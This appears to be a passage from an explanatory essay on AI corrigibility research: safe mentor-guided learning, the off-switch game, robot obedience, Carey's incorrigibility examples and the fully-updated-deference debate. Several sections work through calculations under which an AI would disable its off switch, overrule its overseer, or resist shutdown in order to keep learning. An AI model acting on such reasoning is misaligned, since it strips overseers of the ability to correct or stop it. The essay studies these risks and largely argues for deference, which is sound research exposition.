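The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the mentor behaves in it. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and for a while follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never takes fatal ones. If any hypothesis rules the action out, the agent lets the mentor act instead and learns from what she does. It drops hypotheses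 that become too improbable.

The mentor therefore shows the agent which actions are safe, and the agent learns which safe action is best. If there are no traps, even a mentor who acts at random is good enough. An agent that always let this mentor act for it would do as badly as she does, but Kosoy's agent learns to do better.

For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, the guarantee limits average loss to something on the order of 3% of the maximum reward and handovers to the mentor to about 32, ignoring constants that can be very large. With ten times as many hypotheses, both limits are more than 30 times higher. The guarantee also requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to ensure outside a simple simulation.

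### What one fatal answer does

The three guarantees make different demands on the mentor.

| | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the mentor | Follows one fixed policy from a known class, good or bad | Follows a policy that the agent considers possible, which may include chance | Never takes a fatal action and sometimes takes a best one |
| Benchmark | The mentor | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The best policy |
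| One fatal answer | The agent carries it out and may repeat it in similar cases | The agent carries it out, and that kind of event now has a precedent | The agent carries it out, and the guarantee no longer applies |
| A mentor who is always hostile | The agent learns to act as she does | The agent need only do as well as she would | No guarantee |

None of the algorithms checks the mentor's action before it takes effect, so every question exposes the agent to her mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is a fatal slip, the chance of at least one is about 96% over 32,000 questions and 0.3% over 32. An agent that asks less often because it has learned more is therefore also safer because it is exposed to fewer slips. Plaut and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly cover random slips, since it assumes the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation.

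A dangerous answer from the mentor can also give Kosoy's agent false beliefs. Suppose the mentor takes an action that usually ends in disaster, but this time it doesn't. Under the true hypothesis, the mentor would never take that action, so the agent permanently rules that hypothesis out. It may then treat the action as safe and repeat it.

A second mentor could help with slips. If each mentor independently makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 answers, and the agent acts only when they agree, the chance of a fatal action over 32,000 questions is at most about 0.03%. The agent needs a harmless option for when they disagree, and a second mentor doesn't help if both learned the same fatal technique.

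### The off-switch game

An agent with some knowledge of its own might ignore an answer it considers wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice using a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch.

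Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

A person who always knows whether the action is good would block it when it is bad, which raises the value to 8. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, she blocks a share e of the good actions and allows a share e of the bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth

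0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if the error rate e is below one third. It is worth 6.8 at an error rate of 10% and 2 at 50%.

The limit on her errors depends on the robot's confidence. The next table keeps the same payoffs and varies only the probability that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Deferring pays if her error rate is below |
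|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 46% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |

The value of a veto, like that of a factual answer, depends on how reliable the person is and how uncertain the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, however confident it is. If the person can err and the robot is certain what she wants, it does better to act without her. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car knows where to go and the toddler can't judge the driving.

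Making the robot less certain would make it defer more but also make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance, because a robot with too much uncertainty asks so often that it is inefficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that added uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Advanced systems have many possible actions, so they might lose a lot of value from this kind of caution.

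### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses her orders to estimate her preferences, then chooses the action that best fits this estimate.

If a robot's model of the person giving it orders is correct, its best policy does at least as well on average as following every order. That policy is fully obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the robot gradually learns what she wants and eventually follows an order only when it is the best one. A robot gains more in the long run from disobeying a more error-prone person, but it learns what she wants more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

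These results change when the robot's model leaves out something relevant. Suppose a hospital robot's model includes distance and speed but not infection risk. A nurse orders it to take the long way round an isolation ward. None of the preferences it can represent would justify the longer route, so it treats the order as a mistake and drives through the ward. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robots more obedient for a while, but they still ended up outperforming robots that followed every order.

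A wrong estimate of how often the person errs can be harmless if the robot simply picks the preferences that make her past orders most likely. If she errs in the way the robot's formula assumes, a different error level only multiplies all the estimated preferences by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong estimate can change the ranking under the theoretically best method, which also uses the robot's prior beliefs, because the assumed error level determines how much weight her orders get relative to those beliefs.

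The simple method also provides a test for missing features. A robot that uses it and has seen only one order will follow that order if any preferences it can represent would justify it. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey for an initial period, ten orders in their experiment, and count how many it would have followed if each had been the only one. If it would have refused too many, it should treat its model as incomplete and keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

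### When the agent's own model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that these arguments for deference fail when people most need the agent to defer. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct, but an off switch is meant to stop an agent that has gone wrong.

In one of Carey's examples, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person advising it knows which. In one agent out of ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the agent values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it rates that action higher in either case. The result is therefore −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

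An off switch helps if the programmers write the agent's response to it directly into the code. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent does something else. Working agents earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. If the agent instead treats the switch as just another recommendation, the switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to lose 54 points by obeying. Carey therefore favours safeguards that depend on one small verified part of a system rather than on all of its beliefs.

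Even this safeguard fails if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considers giving the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then the working agents shut down too. Another option is to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down, so that it has no preference. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent slightly worse off, but not if avoiding it brings a slight benefit, such as spare parts from the switch. The outcome depends on details that designers may not be able to control.

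The possibility of such errors can justify deferring to someone who seems too unreliable to defer to. In the off-switch example, suppose the person is wrong 40% of the time. By the robot's figures, acting alone is worth 4 and deferring is worth 3.2, so it should overrule her. But if the action's true chance of being good is 20% instead of 80%, acting alone is worth −14 and deferring is worth −5.2. Overruling her therefore gains 0.8 if the robot's model is right and loses 8.8 if it is wrong in this way. A designer who thinks the chance of such an error is above 1 in 12 should make the robot defer. The designer has to make this calculation because the robot's 80% already includes all of its own uncertainty.

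### An agent that expects to learn more

An agent that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them stop it, but it could also find out what they want in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model leaves out this possibility, because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what the person wants, and then decide whether to act.

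Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into a general objection. Suppose an AI has narrowed people's goals down to two equally likely possibilities when its operators move to switch it off. If it pursued a compromise between the two, it would score 50 out of 100 by the correct goal. If it lets the operators take over, they will pursue the correct goal less skilfully and score 70, so shutting down beats the compromise. But if the AI first avoids the shutdown, then finds out which goal is correct and pursues it, it might score 95. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

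Arbital considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the correct goal by observing people, but this would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI should let people take over only if their actions reflect the correct goal, and if they do, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. Uncertainty that no observation can resolve doesn't help either, because the AI would pursue the average of the remaining goals as if it were a fixed goal.

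The danger is an AI that still has the wrong goal after it has learned everything it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has some reason to keep people around until it asks them the colour, but once they answer "red", it has nothing more to learn from them.

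The same article reports a debate between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on obedience and the off switch, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that designing an AI to discover human values is real progress, even if designers still have to specify how it does so. He compared this to writing a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning people's values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but replied that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI still has no reason to let anyone correct it. Russell also argued that an AI that starts with weak assumptions and learns gradually would still let people switch it off.

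The strength of that last reply depends on how reliable people are and how easily the AI can learn without them. In the off-switch example, deferring to a person with a 10% error rate is worth 6.8. If the robot could bypass her and learn the truth in a way that reduced its payoff by c, it would get 8 − c, so bypassing her is better whenever c is below 1.2. If she never erred, bypassing her would never be better. An early system with few other ways to learn would therefore have good reason to defer, but a highly capable one that could learn with little loss would not.

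A defender of Russell's approach can answer that this is no problem if the AI learns people's true preferences. The 95 points are then real, and stopping the AI would be a mistake. Fully updated deference is a danger only if the AI's starting assumptions exclude the truth or it draws the wrong conclusions from the evidence. That answer is sound, but it makes safety depend on getting the assumptions right, and people want an off switch in case those assumptions are wrong. The disagreement is largely about how likely designers are to succeed, and whether an AI will remain usefully uncertain long enough for them to find their errors.

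An AI can also fail to learn someone's goal even if that person acts perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that one observed action can't make an AI certain of the true goal if another goal would justify the same action. Suppose the AI initially considers two goals equally likely. Only one action is best under the true goal, but that action and another tie for best under the other goal. If the person chooses at random between tied actions, seeing the shared action raises the AI's confidence in the true goal to two thirds. If the same actions are best under both goals, its confidence doesn't change.

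### A power to stop, not to command

The harm a person can do also depends on how much control she has. In the off-switch game, she can only block actions that the robot has proposed. If she is hostile and makes the wrong choice every time, she blocks all the good actions and allows all the bad ones, which lowers the expected value from 4 to −4. Even then, the robot does nothing that it wouldn't have done without her. But a hostile mentor who chooses the action herself could direct a surgical robot to make a fatal cut that it would never have proposed.

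Obeying every order to stop is therefore safer than obeying every order to act, as long as stopping is harmless. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot that is waiting to begin an operation, but it could be an irreversible mistake for a robot that is halfway through one, or for a car on a motorway when a toddler presses the stop switch.
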